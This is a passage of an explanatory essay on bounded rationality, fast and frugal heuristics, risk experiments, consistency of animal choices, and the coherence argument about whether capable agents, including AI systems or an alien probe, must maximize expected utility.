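An agent with a penalty of 3 per adjustment should stop after three adjustments and answer about 74°C. An agent with a penalty of 0.1 should make eight, which brings its answer very close to 70°C. Both agents make the best use of their resources, but only the first has a noticeable bias. Unlike noisy rationality, this model predicts whether the agent's answer will be too high or too low.

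Lieder and his colleagues tested the model with estimation tasks in which they separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher. These results are good evidence that people control how far they adjust, but don't show that human biases in general arise this way.

The theory also faces a regress, because working out the best procedure takes thought, perhaps more than solving the original problem. Its defenders reply that evolution or learning can find good procedures without the agent comparing them. This is plausible for a person estimating everyday quantities, but less so for an agent in a situation that neither its history nor its designers prepared it for. Friedman's argument about firms has a similar limit, because it depends on the market having eliminated bad firms.

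### When a simple rule is more accurate

In the anchoring example, an agent saves effort by accepting some inaccuracy. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can also be more accurate than a more elaborate method if it suits the environment. He and his collaborators call such rules fast and frugal heuristics.

The take-the-best heuristic compares two options on a series of clues, starting with the most reliable. To guess which of two German cities has more inhabitants, a person might first ask whether one of them is the capital. If that doesn't separate them, she might ask whether only one has a team in the top football league. She bases her answer on the first clue on which the cities differ and ignores the rest.

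In a 1999 study, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue a weight and adds up the results. They used 20 real datasets on subjects such as city populations, house prices and school dropout rates. They trained each method on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Average number of clues used | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
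|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did better on the data used to fit it because its weights could match the details of that data. Some of those details were accidents of a small sample, so the weights did worse on new cases.

How well simple rules work depends on the environment. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list conditions under which such rules make accurate decisions, including one in which no combination of less important clues can outweigh a more important one. For example, if four yes-or-no clues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, take-the-best always agrees with the weighted sum, because each weight is more than the sum of the smaller ones. If all four have equal weight, take-the-best may follow one clue even when the other three point the other way.

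Gigerenzer's comparison shows that regression can be the wrong benchmark, but it doesn't show that ignoring information is the best policy. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love found in 2018 that take-the-best and ordinary regression lie at opposite ends of a range of methods. In their simulations, those in between, which gave some information less weight without discarding it, did better than either. A mind with enough computing power might therefore not need the human shortcut, even in environments where it works well for humans.

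Moving an agent out of its usual environment can also turn a good rule into a bad one. Newly hatched sea turtles head for the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach leads them to the sea. Near a lit road, the same rule leads them inland. An observer who saw hatchlings only near lit roads might conclude that they wanted to reach the road.

### Oprea's riskless lotteries

If human biases about risk come from limited computing, they might disappear in a mind that calculates easily. The economist Ryan Oprea tested part of this idea in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024) by removing the risk from lotteries while leaving the arithmetic. Participants saw sets of 100 boxes containing sums of money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, a participant would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the version Oprea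 calls a deterministic mirror, she would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Participants stated what each set was worth to them.

Prospect theory's distorted probabilities produce a fourfold pattern with lotteries, in which people take risks for unlikely gains and to avoid likely losses, but play safe with likely gains and unlikely losses. This pattern should not appear with a mirror, because its payoff is certain, and valuing a certain $22.50 at any other amount is a mistake that can lose money.

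Yet in the main experiment, with 184 people, the fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who showed more of these patterns with mirrors also tended to show more with lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea classified 82% of participants as showing the patterns without risk, and 14% as showing them only when there was risk. He concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk consists of mistakes people make when something is hard to value.

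Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Oprea's data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and attributed his results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had answered at least one comprehension question wrongly. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

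Careless answers alone could have produced the pattern. Someone who picks amounts at random between $0 and $25 will give $12.50 on average, whatever the question. That is far too high for a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and far too low for a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50. The same person would look careless in both tasks, which could explain the correlation between them.

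Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the critics' result depends on using the median. Even among people who made no comprehension errors, the average valuation of mirrors departed from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about three quarters of individual valuation errors went that way. He also says that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that error rates fell sharply as people received feedback.

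The first of these replies doesn't rule out careless answering. A person picking a value at random between $0 and $25 would overvalue the 10% mirror nine times out of ten, so random answers also tend to match prospect theory's predictions. Experiments that make it clear that there is no risk provide better evidence.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments with more than 4,000 people in total. In one, participants chose between a simple payment and a more complicated one, with payoffs arranged so that an agent who cared only about the average amount would choose the simple payment half the time. People chose the simple payment 78% of the time when the complicated one was a real gamble, and 60% of the time when it was riskless. The researchers then gave another group a prominent reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk. This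 group chose the simple payment 76% of the time when the complicated one was a real gamble, and 53% of the time when it was riskless.

People in the reminder group still chose the lower payment in 27% of the riskless tasks. Their mistakes mostly no longer favoured the simple option, which made them look more like the random errors of noisy rationality than like risk aversion. In another experiment, 82% of people said they had done some arithmetic in the riskless tasks but only 48% in the risky ones, which suggests that they approached the two differently. Errors on comprehension questions also predicted later misunderstandings, even after people had seen the right answers, which weakens Oprea's defence of his training.

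These experiments tested caution about small gambles and the common ratio effect, which is the switch people make between the 3,000 and 4,000 prizes in the earlier example. The evidence now favours the view that most people's caution is a response to the risk itself. The experiments did not test the fourfold pattern, part of which may still come from the difficulty of valuing lotteries.

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that the patterns can occur without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory. He points out that Kahneman and Tversky based the theory partly on general features of perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature by comparison with what they are used to. They also regarded the resulting choices as irrational. In his view, the difficulty of a choice helps explain the patterns but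 does not replace them.

Whether another mind would undervalue a 90% chance as people do depends on why people do it. If they do it because multiplying is hard for them, a machine that multiplies easily has no such reason to do the same. If they do it because they dislike uncertainty, another mind may or may not share that dislike. If the cause is how human senses register change, other animals with similar nervous systems might show the same pattern, but other minds need not. A machine could also copy the pattern from human data, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note is one way biases enter systems that learn statistically.

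### What a bounded model needs to know

To apply one of these models to an alien probe, an analyst needs information that she could normally get only by studying the probe. She needs to know how much time and energy it uses to compute, because that determines how long it keeps improving an answer. She needs to know its usual environment, because its rules of thumb will suit the places it was built to explore and may work badly here. She also needs to know which procedures it can run. A probe that compares every possible response to an approaching spacecraft may behave very differently from one that can only look up a response in a list, even if both have the same goal.

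After observing an agent, a modeller could choose assumptions about its limits to fit what it did, which makes the theory look unfalsifiable. If the set H contains only the procedure the agent used, that procedure is automatically the best available, and any behaviour becomes resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths's method includes revising the assumed limits when a model fails to match the data. Bernheim and colleagues avoid describing poor choices as mistakes partly because it is so hard to tell a sensible shortcut from a bad one.

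Researchers can avoid this problem by fitting the assumptions on one task and testing them on another. In the Everest example, suppose an observer sees the answer 74°C and knows how quickly each adjustment reduces the error. She can infer that the agent's penalty for each adjustment is between about 1.9 and 3.75 units. If she then doubles the penalty for errors, any adjustment penalty in that range implies exactly one more adjustment and an answer of about 72°C. If the agent still says 74°C, the model was wrong. Lieder's experiments tested the theory similarly, by changing the penalties for time and error and checking whether people adjusted more or less.

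That method requires at least two observations of the same agent. Without them, the analyst can use only limits she knows from other sources. Engineers can measure how much time and energy a familiar computer uses for each operation. For the probe, physics sets only a few limits. If its builders live ten light years away, it has to wait at least twenty years for an answer from them, so it must make urgent decisions with the computing power it carries. The analyst still can't infer from this whether the probe calculates expected utilities, accepts the first adequate option, or follows a rule written for other solar systems.

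## Whether other animals choose consistently

Nobody has a record of the alien probe's choices, but researchers can watch animals choose as often as they like. Animals are the best available test of whether rational-choice theory works for minds that nobody designed and that aren't human. They can't say what they want, so most experiments check whether their choices fit together in these ways:

- Transitivity: the animal's preferences don't run in circles.
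- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding C doesn't change the preference between A and B. (This is not the independence axiom, which concerns lotteries.)
- Regularity: adding C never makes the animal choose A more often than before.

An agent that has one fixed ranking and always takes its favourite available option satisfies all three. Animals rarely choose the same option every time, so researchers usually compare how often they choose each one. For example, a bird violates regularity if it chooses A in 50% of trials when the only alternative is B, but in 65% when C is also available.

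### Why selection might favour consistency

Animals that get more food for the same time and danger tend to leave more offspring, so selection should favour those that choose as if they were maximizing fitness. Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, trace this idea to a 1966 paper by Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka, who asked what a species would eat if it acted "in the most economical fashion". MacArthur and Pianka hoped that selection had often produced such behaviour, but treated this as a hypothesis to test. If the hypothesis is right, we can replace utility with fitness, and an animal's choices should be as consistent as any other maximizer's.

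However, selection can only favour behaviour that an animal's development can produce. The best trait also can't spread to the whole population if it requires two different versions of a gene, because parents who have the trait will produce some offspring without it.

Evolved rules can also fail in unfamiliar settings, as the sea turtles' rule does near lit roads. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, by Houston, McNamara and Steer, argues that selection has had no chance to remove rules that work badly in a laboratory if the animal's ancestors never encountered similar conditions.

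### A model of circular choice

An animal that maximizes its long-term rate of food gain can appear to have circular preferences. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) modelled such an animal in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the model assumes that the options available now are a guide to those available soon, and that at least one of them takes a different amount of time to handle. The researchers used the chances of each food appearing or disappearing to calculate which food the animal should take from each pair. In some cases it should take A over B, B over C, and C over A.

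The following simplified example uses invented numbers, with fixed times instead of probabilities.

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | How long it stays available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 units | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| B | 8 units | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| C | 4 units | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

When the animal isn't eating one of these foods, it gets one unit of energy a minute elsewhere. It wants as much energy as possible over the next six minutes.

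1. Offered A and B, it can eat only one, because the other disappears in the meantime. A gives 10 units plus 2 from elsewhere, a total of 12. B gives 8 plus 2, a total of 10. It takes A.
2. Offered B and C, it again gets only one. B gives a total of 10, while C gives 4 plus 4 from elsewhere, a total of 8. It takes B.
3. Offered A and C, it can eat C first and still find A waiting, for a total of 14. If it starts with A, C disappears and the total is 12. It takes C.

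An observer who recorded only which food the animal took first would conclude that its preferences are circular, even though the animal got as much food as it could every time.

The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News (*Why 'irrational' choices can be rational*, 2014) that such choices only seem to violate transitivity, because there are more than three options. The example supports him, since "C and then A" is a different option from C alone, and the animal ranks its plans consistently: C and then A (14), A (12), B (10), C (8). The model therefore shows that an observer who overlooks what the animal expects to happen next can make a wrong prediction from two correct observations, but it doesn't show that selection favours inconsistent preferences over complete plans.

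Animals may also behave this way when it no longer benefits them. If an experimenter removes the unchosen food after every choice, the animal can't have C and then A. But the animal may still start with C if food like A usually stayed around in its ancestors' environment. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues suggest in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* that some apparent irrationality in laboratories arises like this. The biologist Tanya Latty told Nature News that wild animals mostly decide whether to eat what they have found or keep looking, and rarely see all their options at once.

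An option can also matter as insurance. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, found that an unchosen option can change the best choice by protecting the animal against a run of bad luck. Suppose a predator will starve unless it catches something in its next two hunts:

| Herd | Chance that the hunt kills the predator | Chance of food if it survives |
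|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | 50% |
| Middling | 1% | 80% |
| Dangerous | 2% | 100% |

With only the safe and middling herds nearby, the predator should start with the middling one. That gives it a 94.9% chance of surviving both the hunts and hunger, against 89.6% if it starts with the safe herd. If the dangerous herd is also nearby, the predator can start with the safe herd and attack the dangerous one only if the first hunt fails. This raises its chance of survival to 99%, against 98.6% if it starts with the middling herd. The presence of the dangerous herd therefore reverses the predator's preference between the other two, even though the predator doesn't attack the dangerous herd first.

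*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* describes a similar model of a predator choosing between herds. It also notes that in McNamara and colleagues' food-gathering model, the violations occur only when options may be unavailable later.

### The starling experiment

A person who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, and ice cream to lamb afterwards, isn't being inconsistent. Experimenters can easily cause this kind of change in an animal's preferences by accident. They can describe the options to a person, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them, and in a feeding experiment that means eating.

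*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) tested whether such differences in hunger could make European starlings look irrational. The birds chose between a larger reward after a longer delay and a smaller reward after a shorter one. Both gave 0.5 units of food per second of delay. During training, the birds also encountered one of two decoys, worse options that gave 0.25 units per second of delay. After each feeding opportunity, they waited 60 seconds for the next.

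Because of that wait, some decoys fed the birds better than others. The amounts and delays below are illustrative, but their ratios match the study's.

| Option | Food | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per minute, including the 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward | 5 units | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Smaller reward | 2 units | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Rich decoy | 5 units | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
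| Poor decoy | 1 unit | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

A bird trained with the poor decoy would be hungrier by the time it chose between the two main rewards. If its preference between them changed, an experimenter might credit the decoy with an effect that came from hunger. The researchers separated these explanations with three comparisons:

- Hunger without decoys. The birds met no decoys, but extra food imitated the difference in intake that the decoys would have caused. Birds that had eaten less chose the larger reward more often (p = 0.008).
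- Decoys and hunger together. Six birds trained with each decoy in turn and ate whatever they earned. They tended to choose the larger reward more often with the poor decoy, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).
- Decoys without a difference in hunger. Another six birds trained with the same decoys, but extra food cancelled the difference in intake. Their preference showed no detectable change (p = 0.68).

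The researchers also compared trials with and without a decoy on offer. When they compared trials across the two decoy treatments, the birds whose intake varied appeared to violate regularity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. These violations disappeared when the researchers compared trials within one treatment, where the birds had eaten the same amount.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested only six birds, so they could have missed a small effect of the decoys themselves. But they could produce the change in preference with food alone and could no longer detect it once they equalized intake, which makes hunger the better explanation here. They don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animal choice.

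Their explanation of why hunger matters is that each extra unit of food benefits a well-fed bird less. Suppose the benefit equals the square root of the bird's food reserves. For a hungry bird with 4 units, the larger reward brings the total to 9 and the smaller one to 6, so choosing the smaller one reduces the benefit by √9 − √6 = 0.55. For a bird with 20 units, the same mistake reduces it by √25 − √22 = 0.31. With β at 3, the noisy-rationality formula gives the hungry bird an 84% chance of taking the larger reward and the well-fed bird a 72% chance. Both have the same utility function, but an observer who ignored their reserves would see an unexplained change of preference.

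### Evidence from other birds and mammals

The same problem affects earlier experiments. In one that Schuck-Paim and colleagues re-examined, gray jays made 25 choices between tubes with raisins half a metre inside, where fetching them presumably felt risky. One group chose between one raisin and three, and the other between two single raisins. Both groups then chose between one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres inside. The jays that had seen only single raisins were more willing to go deeper for three. The experimenters interpreted this as past options biasing the jays' judgment. But these jays had collected only 25 raisins, compared with about 62 in the other group, so they also had more to gain from another three.

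When experimenters added a poor third flower to a choice between two others, hummingbirds shifted towards whichever of the two gave energy faster. About a fifth of their visits went to the poor flower, so they were probably taking in less energy. That could explain the shift, but nobody had measured their intake closely enough to know.

Hunger can also change how consistently an animal follows the same preferences. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, offered six marmosets every pairing of five foods, twice in each of three conditions. The monkeys' choices ran in a circle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in 15.8% of possible triples when they were sated, 15.4% when they were neither sated nor especially hungry, and 5.4% when they were hungry. Random choices would produce circles in 25% of triples, and an earlier study of people had found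 4%. Each monkey's food preferences didn't detectably change, so hunger seems to have made the monkeys more careful. Yamada also suggests that well-fed monkeys may have been sampling other foods to check their value. With only six monkeys and two choices per pair, a circle doesn't show that a monkey had circular preferences.

Repeated choices make it easier to tell whether circular preferences are accidental. Biologists have questioned honeybees' rationality since at least Sharoni Shafir's work in 1994. Yamada cites a study that looked for circles in honeybees' usual choices and found them in some bees, but not in most.

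*Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* (Rivalan, Winter and Nachev, 2017) found no violations of transitivity, regularity or independence of irrelevant alternatives in the choices of 15 mice. The mice drank from four dispensers in their home cage, each making several hundred visits a night. The dispensers differed either in how much water they gave or in how often they gave it. Rivalan and colleagues argue that consistency is the norm when experimenters properly control an animal's physical state and what it knows.

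The mouse experiment only weakly supports such a broad claim, because the mice never had to trade one advantage against another. A drop of 22 microlitres is simply better than one of 6. Rivalan and colleagues note that, with one exception, researchers had found violations only when options differed in more than one respect. Fruit flies provide some evidence about more complex choices. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) found that males ranked several genetic lines of females transitively and had more offspring as a result.

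Capuchin monkeys are the best-known example of animals that seem to treat losses as humans do. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006), Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchins to trade tokens for food. The monkeys bought more of a food when its price fell, as economic theory predicts. They also chose between two experimenters who gave the same amount of apple on average. One showed a single piece and sometimes added another, while the other showed two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys preferred the experimenter who sometimes added a piece, which looked like loss aversion.

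Alan Silberberg and colleagues challenged this reading in *On Loss Aversion in Capuchin Monkeys* (2008). They argued that the monkeys preferred one trade because the two differed in how long they had to wait for food. If they are right, the monkeys' response to prices still looks rational, but the trading experiment is no longer evidence that capuchins weigh losses as people do.

### Slime moulds and worms

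The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell without neurons. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, it consistently picks the better of two options that differ in only one respect, such as food concentration. But *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that its preferences between foods changed when Latty and Madeleine Beekman gave it more options. The paper also notes that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants, which choose nests collectively, avoid this effect in some situations.

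Researchers have found a clearer mechanism in the worm *C. elegans*. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms chose among three locations, two of which had attractive smells. When the third had no smell, about twice as many worms went to the first smell as to the second. When the third location had a smell too, only about 10% of the worms went there, but the second smell now attracted about twice as many worms as the first. The researchers attribute such reversals to interactions between smells inside single sensory neurons.

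The worm result is harder to explain by hunger than the jay and hummingbird results, because the experiment tested innate responses and the worms didn't have to learn about the options by eating them. So some context effects in animals seem to be real. They don't require anything like human reasoning, since even a slime mould shows one.

### Knowing the agent's state and options

Before calling an animal irrational, an observer needs to know its condition and what its options are from its point of view. The starlings looked inconsistent to anyone who ignored how much they had eaten. The animal in the model looked inconsistent to anyone who thought it was choosing one food rather than a sequence. The alien probe could also look inconsistent if it approached one spacecraft and avoided an identical one a month later. It may have used up fuel in between, or learned that another probe was on its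 way.

Predicting an animal's choice may require knowing its past state as well as its current one. Fawcett and colleagues describe experiments in which birds, insects and fish preferred a food source they had learned about while hungry, even when another was just as good or better. They suggest that this bias could have evolved because hunger is a sign of bad conditions, in which choosing well matters most.

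Hidden states and extra options, like assumed limits on computation, can make almost any behaviour seem rational unless researchers test the explanation on new choices. Huneman and Martens argue that many apparent violations disappear when we describe the choices differently. *Irrational choice and the value of information* defends this redescription because failed predictions help biologists improve their models. The hunger explanation correctly predicted that extra food would remove the starlings' apparent inconsistency. Fawcett and colleagues likewise predict that some biases will be stronger in animals that depend on patchy, short-lived food, such as fruit or nectar, than in grazing animals. An analyst who explained the probe's behaviour by its fuel level would also need to test that explanation on new choices.

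### Minds without a shared ancestry

All these organisms are related to us, so a bias they share with people might come from a common ancestor or might have evolved separately because it was useful. We can infer much about extraterrestrials from a shared bias only if it evolved separately.

Some evidence favours separate evolution. Many animals respond less to a reward if they have recently had better ones. Fawcett and colleagues report that studies have found this effect in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. Starlings are much more closely related to pigeons than to bees, so inheritance from a common ancestor can't be the whole explanation. The pattern might reflect differences in how these species live, or in what their nervous systems allow.

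If the probe's builders evolved, selection probably gave them decision rules that worked well for their ancestors. That is some reason to expect rough consistency in choices that often affected survival. It is much weaker evidence about choices their ancestors never faced, such as whether to visit another solar system.

It also doesn't show how cautious they would be. Suppose one type of organism has 2 offspring every year, while another has 5 in good years and an average of 0.5 in bad ones, and good and bad years are equally common. The second type averages 2.75 a year, but over one good and one bad year its lineage multiplies by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, while the first type's multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4. So selection favours the cautious type if everyone has good and bad years together. If each individual's luck is independent, the average matters more and the risky type does better in a large population.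 Two evolved species could differ in their attitude to risk simply because one lived with droughts that struck everyone at once.

The probe might not share our ancestry or be a product of natural selection. Its builders may have tested many designs and kept the best, but that would favour whatever they wanted from a probe, and only in the situations they tested. Results from the slime mould and the worm suggest that context effects can arise in very simple systems when the response to one option interferes with the response to another. Whether the probe has such effects would depend on how its builders made it.

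## Whether exploitation forces agents to become consistent

Evidence from animals is of little use for predicting a mind with no shared ancestry, but one well-known argument doesn't depend on ancestry. According to this argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences will waste things it cares about, so any sufficiently capable agent will have become consistent. If that is right, we can apply expected utility theory to an alien probe without knowing who built it.

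The AI researcher Steve Omohundro published a version in 2007, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in later essays. People usually call it the coherence argument. It has three steps:

1. If an agent doesn't choose as if it maximized expected utility, there is some situation in which it will follow a dominated strategy. This means that another available strategy would have been better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.
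2. A sufficiently capable agent won't follow dominated strategies.
3. A sufficiently capable agent will therefore choose as if it maximized expected utility.

### A money pump, trade by trade

The usual illustration of the first step is an agent whose preferences run in a circle. It prefers B to C, A to B, and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C and 100 pennies, and a trader offers it three swaps.

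| Trade | The agent gives up | It receives | Pennies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C and a penny | B | 99 |
| 2 | B and a penny | A | 98 |
| 3 | A and a penny | C | 97 |

The agent wanted each of these trades, but it now holds what it started with and has three fewer pennies. After 33 rounds, it has one penny left.

Exploitation requires a trader who knows the agent's preferences, has the goods to hand and wants the money. But an agent can sometimes suffer the same kind of loss without a trader. If a probe preferred orbit A to B, B to C and C to A, and burned fuel on each transfer, it could keep switching orbits until it ran out of fuel.

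The pump in the table also works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the agent knows that the trader will offer each swap once, in this order, and will leave after any refusal. It can predict that if it holds A, it will pay to swap A for C. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave it with C again, three pennies poorer, and it would rather keep B. So it pays a penny for B, which it prefers to C, and refuses the second trade. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents that know every offer in advance. An agent with a good memory can also protect itself by refusing any trade that would complete a circle.

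Finally, the agent has to care about the money it loses, and about which item it holds rather than about the trading itself. Even then, it could resolve the conflict by caring less about money instead of giving up its circular preferences.

### Thornley's objection to the theorems

People who make the coherence argument often cite mathematical theorems to support its first step. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of these theorems establishes that step.

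The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not cover what happens to an agent that violates its four preference axioms. The same is true of Savage's theorem and its axioms.

Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and also a 60% chance of no rain will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. She loses 20p whatever the weather. But this shows only that her probabilities should add up to 100%, and an agent whose probabilities do can still have preferences that violate the axioms.

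The closest candidate is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximizing expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

So the first step needs a separate argument for completeness. The pump in the table doesn't provide one, because it works only on agents that have a preference between every pair of items.

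### An agent with incomplete preferences

An agent's preferences are incomplete if it can't rank two options and doesn't consider them equally good. To tell this apart from indifference, we can improve one option slightly. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has what he calls a preferential gap.

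Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. She prefers A to A-minus, but can't rank B against either. She holds A, and a trader makes two offers:

1. He offers B for A. She has no preference, so she may accept.
2. He then offers A-minus for B. Again she has no preference and may accept.

If she accepts both trades, she ends up with only the egg when she could have kept the egg and the dollar. But unlike the agent with circular preferences, she had no positive reason to make either trade.

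Thornley proposes a rule that protects her, which is never to choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up A, she refuses A-minus and keeps the album. She hasn't lost anything by her own standards, because she doesn't consider the album worse than the egg and the dollar. Refusing A-minus doesn't go against her preferences either.

In other cases, the rule can't force an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming. Suppose such an agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, but the agent prefers Y to Z. Because its preferences are transitive, Z is worse than X too. The agent would have seen in advance that both later options were worse than X and taken X, so it would never have faced this choice.

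The original rule led to bad choices after bad luck. An agent might turn down a sure 40 units for an even chance of 100 or 10, and get 10. If someone then offered to replace the 10 with 35, the rule would forbid the agent from accepting, because 35 is worse than the 40 it turned down. When a reader raised this kind of case, Thornley restricted the rule to situations in which the agent has learned nothing new since turning down the earlier option.

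The philosopher Johan Gustafsson rejects this kind of escape. He thinks a rational agent considers only what it can still get, so once A is no longer available, it can't be a reason to refuse A-minus. That may be right about rationality, though it is hard to see why a person shouldn't consider what she gave up. But people use the coherence argument to predict what capable agents will do, and Thornley points out that an agent may well take its past choices into account if doing so protects it.

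### Replies to Thornley

Several readers objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They would use the term for any theorem that derives some property of an agent from principles of good choice, including the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. One critic said the same reasoning would imply that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley replied that people can use the term as they like, but that no theorem establishes the first step of the argument. The critics' complaint about his title is fair, but it doesn't fix the argument.

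A more serious reply is that an agent that follows the rule for long enough may become indistinguishable in behaviour from one with complete preferences. Once the woman has swapped A for the album, she will refuse A-minus, just as she would if she preferred the album, and every option she turns down rules out some later choices. Thornley accepts that the agent will behave this way after a wide enough variety of choices, but says that it could take a very long time or never happen. Early on, an observer also can't tell which complete ranking the agent will end up imitating, because that depends on which offers come first and on what the agent picks when it has no preference.

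The rule has drawbacks too. The agent has to remember what it has turned down, and it could have used that memory for something else. It also may not know which offers are coming, as would be the case for a probe entering an unfamiliar solar system. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C but can't rank A against C. Given a choice between A and C, it might take C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, when it could have had A for free. If it had known about the later offers, it would have taken A at the start. Thornley says he has become less sure that advanced AI systems would have such knowledge, so there may be some reason to expect their preferences to be transitive.

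The AI researcher John Wentworth thinks there is pressure towards completeness as well. He had earlier argued that a system with incomplete preferences can be seen as a committee whose members each maximize their own utility and can veto any trade. In *Why Not Subagents?* he reports a counterargument he credits to Nate Soares, that the members would make contracts with each other and so complete the system's preferences.

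Suppose one part of a probe wants geological data and another wants biological data, and each vetoes any trade that costs it data. The next opportunity is equally likely to offer three units of biological data for one of geological data, or the reverse. Without a contract, whichever part would lose data vetoes the trade. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each part has an even chance of gaining three units or losing one, for an average gain of one. The agreement gives the probe as a whole a fixed way of trading one kind of data for the other.

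A reply to *Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent can follow Thornley's rule and avoid the loss if it can see the whole sequence of trades. Otherwise, the reply argues, it won't know that it missed anything and will have no reason to change its preferences. The second claim seems too quick, because losses can have consequences even if the agent doesn't notice them. The agent's designers might notice, or it might lose out to a rival that wastes less.

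### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Suppose the coherence argument works anyway, and the probe chooses as if it maximized expected utility. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that we could not predict anything about its behaviour from this alone.

His reason is that we can write down a utility function for any behaviour. After each possible history of the world, the function gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to every other action, so the agent always gets the highest possible score. A robot that twitches at random maximizes a function of this kind, and so does the agent in the money pump. Its function gives 1 to swapping C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and 0 to anything else. Having C after three trades counts as a different outcome from having C at the beginning, so its preferences no longer run in a circle.

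Ordinary people have preferences over sequences of events. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveler, because she wanted to visit Paris and come back.

Observers can make many inconsistent choices look consistent by describing the outcomes in more detail. Shah points out that if there is no limit on the detail, the conclusion of the coherence argument is true of everything, including a rock. If outcomes have to be things like items and money, the conclusion rules out some behaviour, but then someone has to show that the agent cares about those things, which can't be done with the theorems.

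Shah accepts that advanced AI systems may pursue goals, since people may well build them to do so. He considers this a separate argument, which depends on facts about people and how they build AI.

### Grace's reply

Grace agrees that consistency doesn't rule out any behaviour, but says it can still make some behaviour more likely. She also distinguishes the preferences an observer could attribute to an agent from whatever inside the agent produces its choices.

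Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes.

An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence, or simply likes agreeing to things. But suppose that what drives its choices is a desire for a good membership and a desire to save money, and that it weighs them differently each time. It is then wasting money by its own standards, however we describe its behaviour from outside. Grace identifies three ways in which this could lead to change:

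- The agent notices the waste and revises its preferences.
- Whatever produces the agent, such as its designers or a selection process, makes it more consistent.
- More consistent agents outcompete it.

Training can work in the second way. If developers reward an AI system according to the final result, a habit of making choices that lead back to where it started will lower its score, and training will tend to remove the habit.

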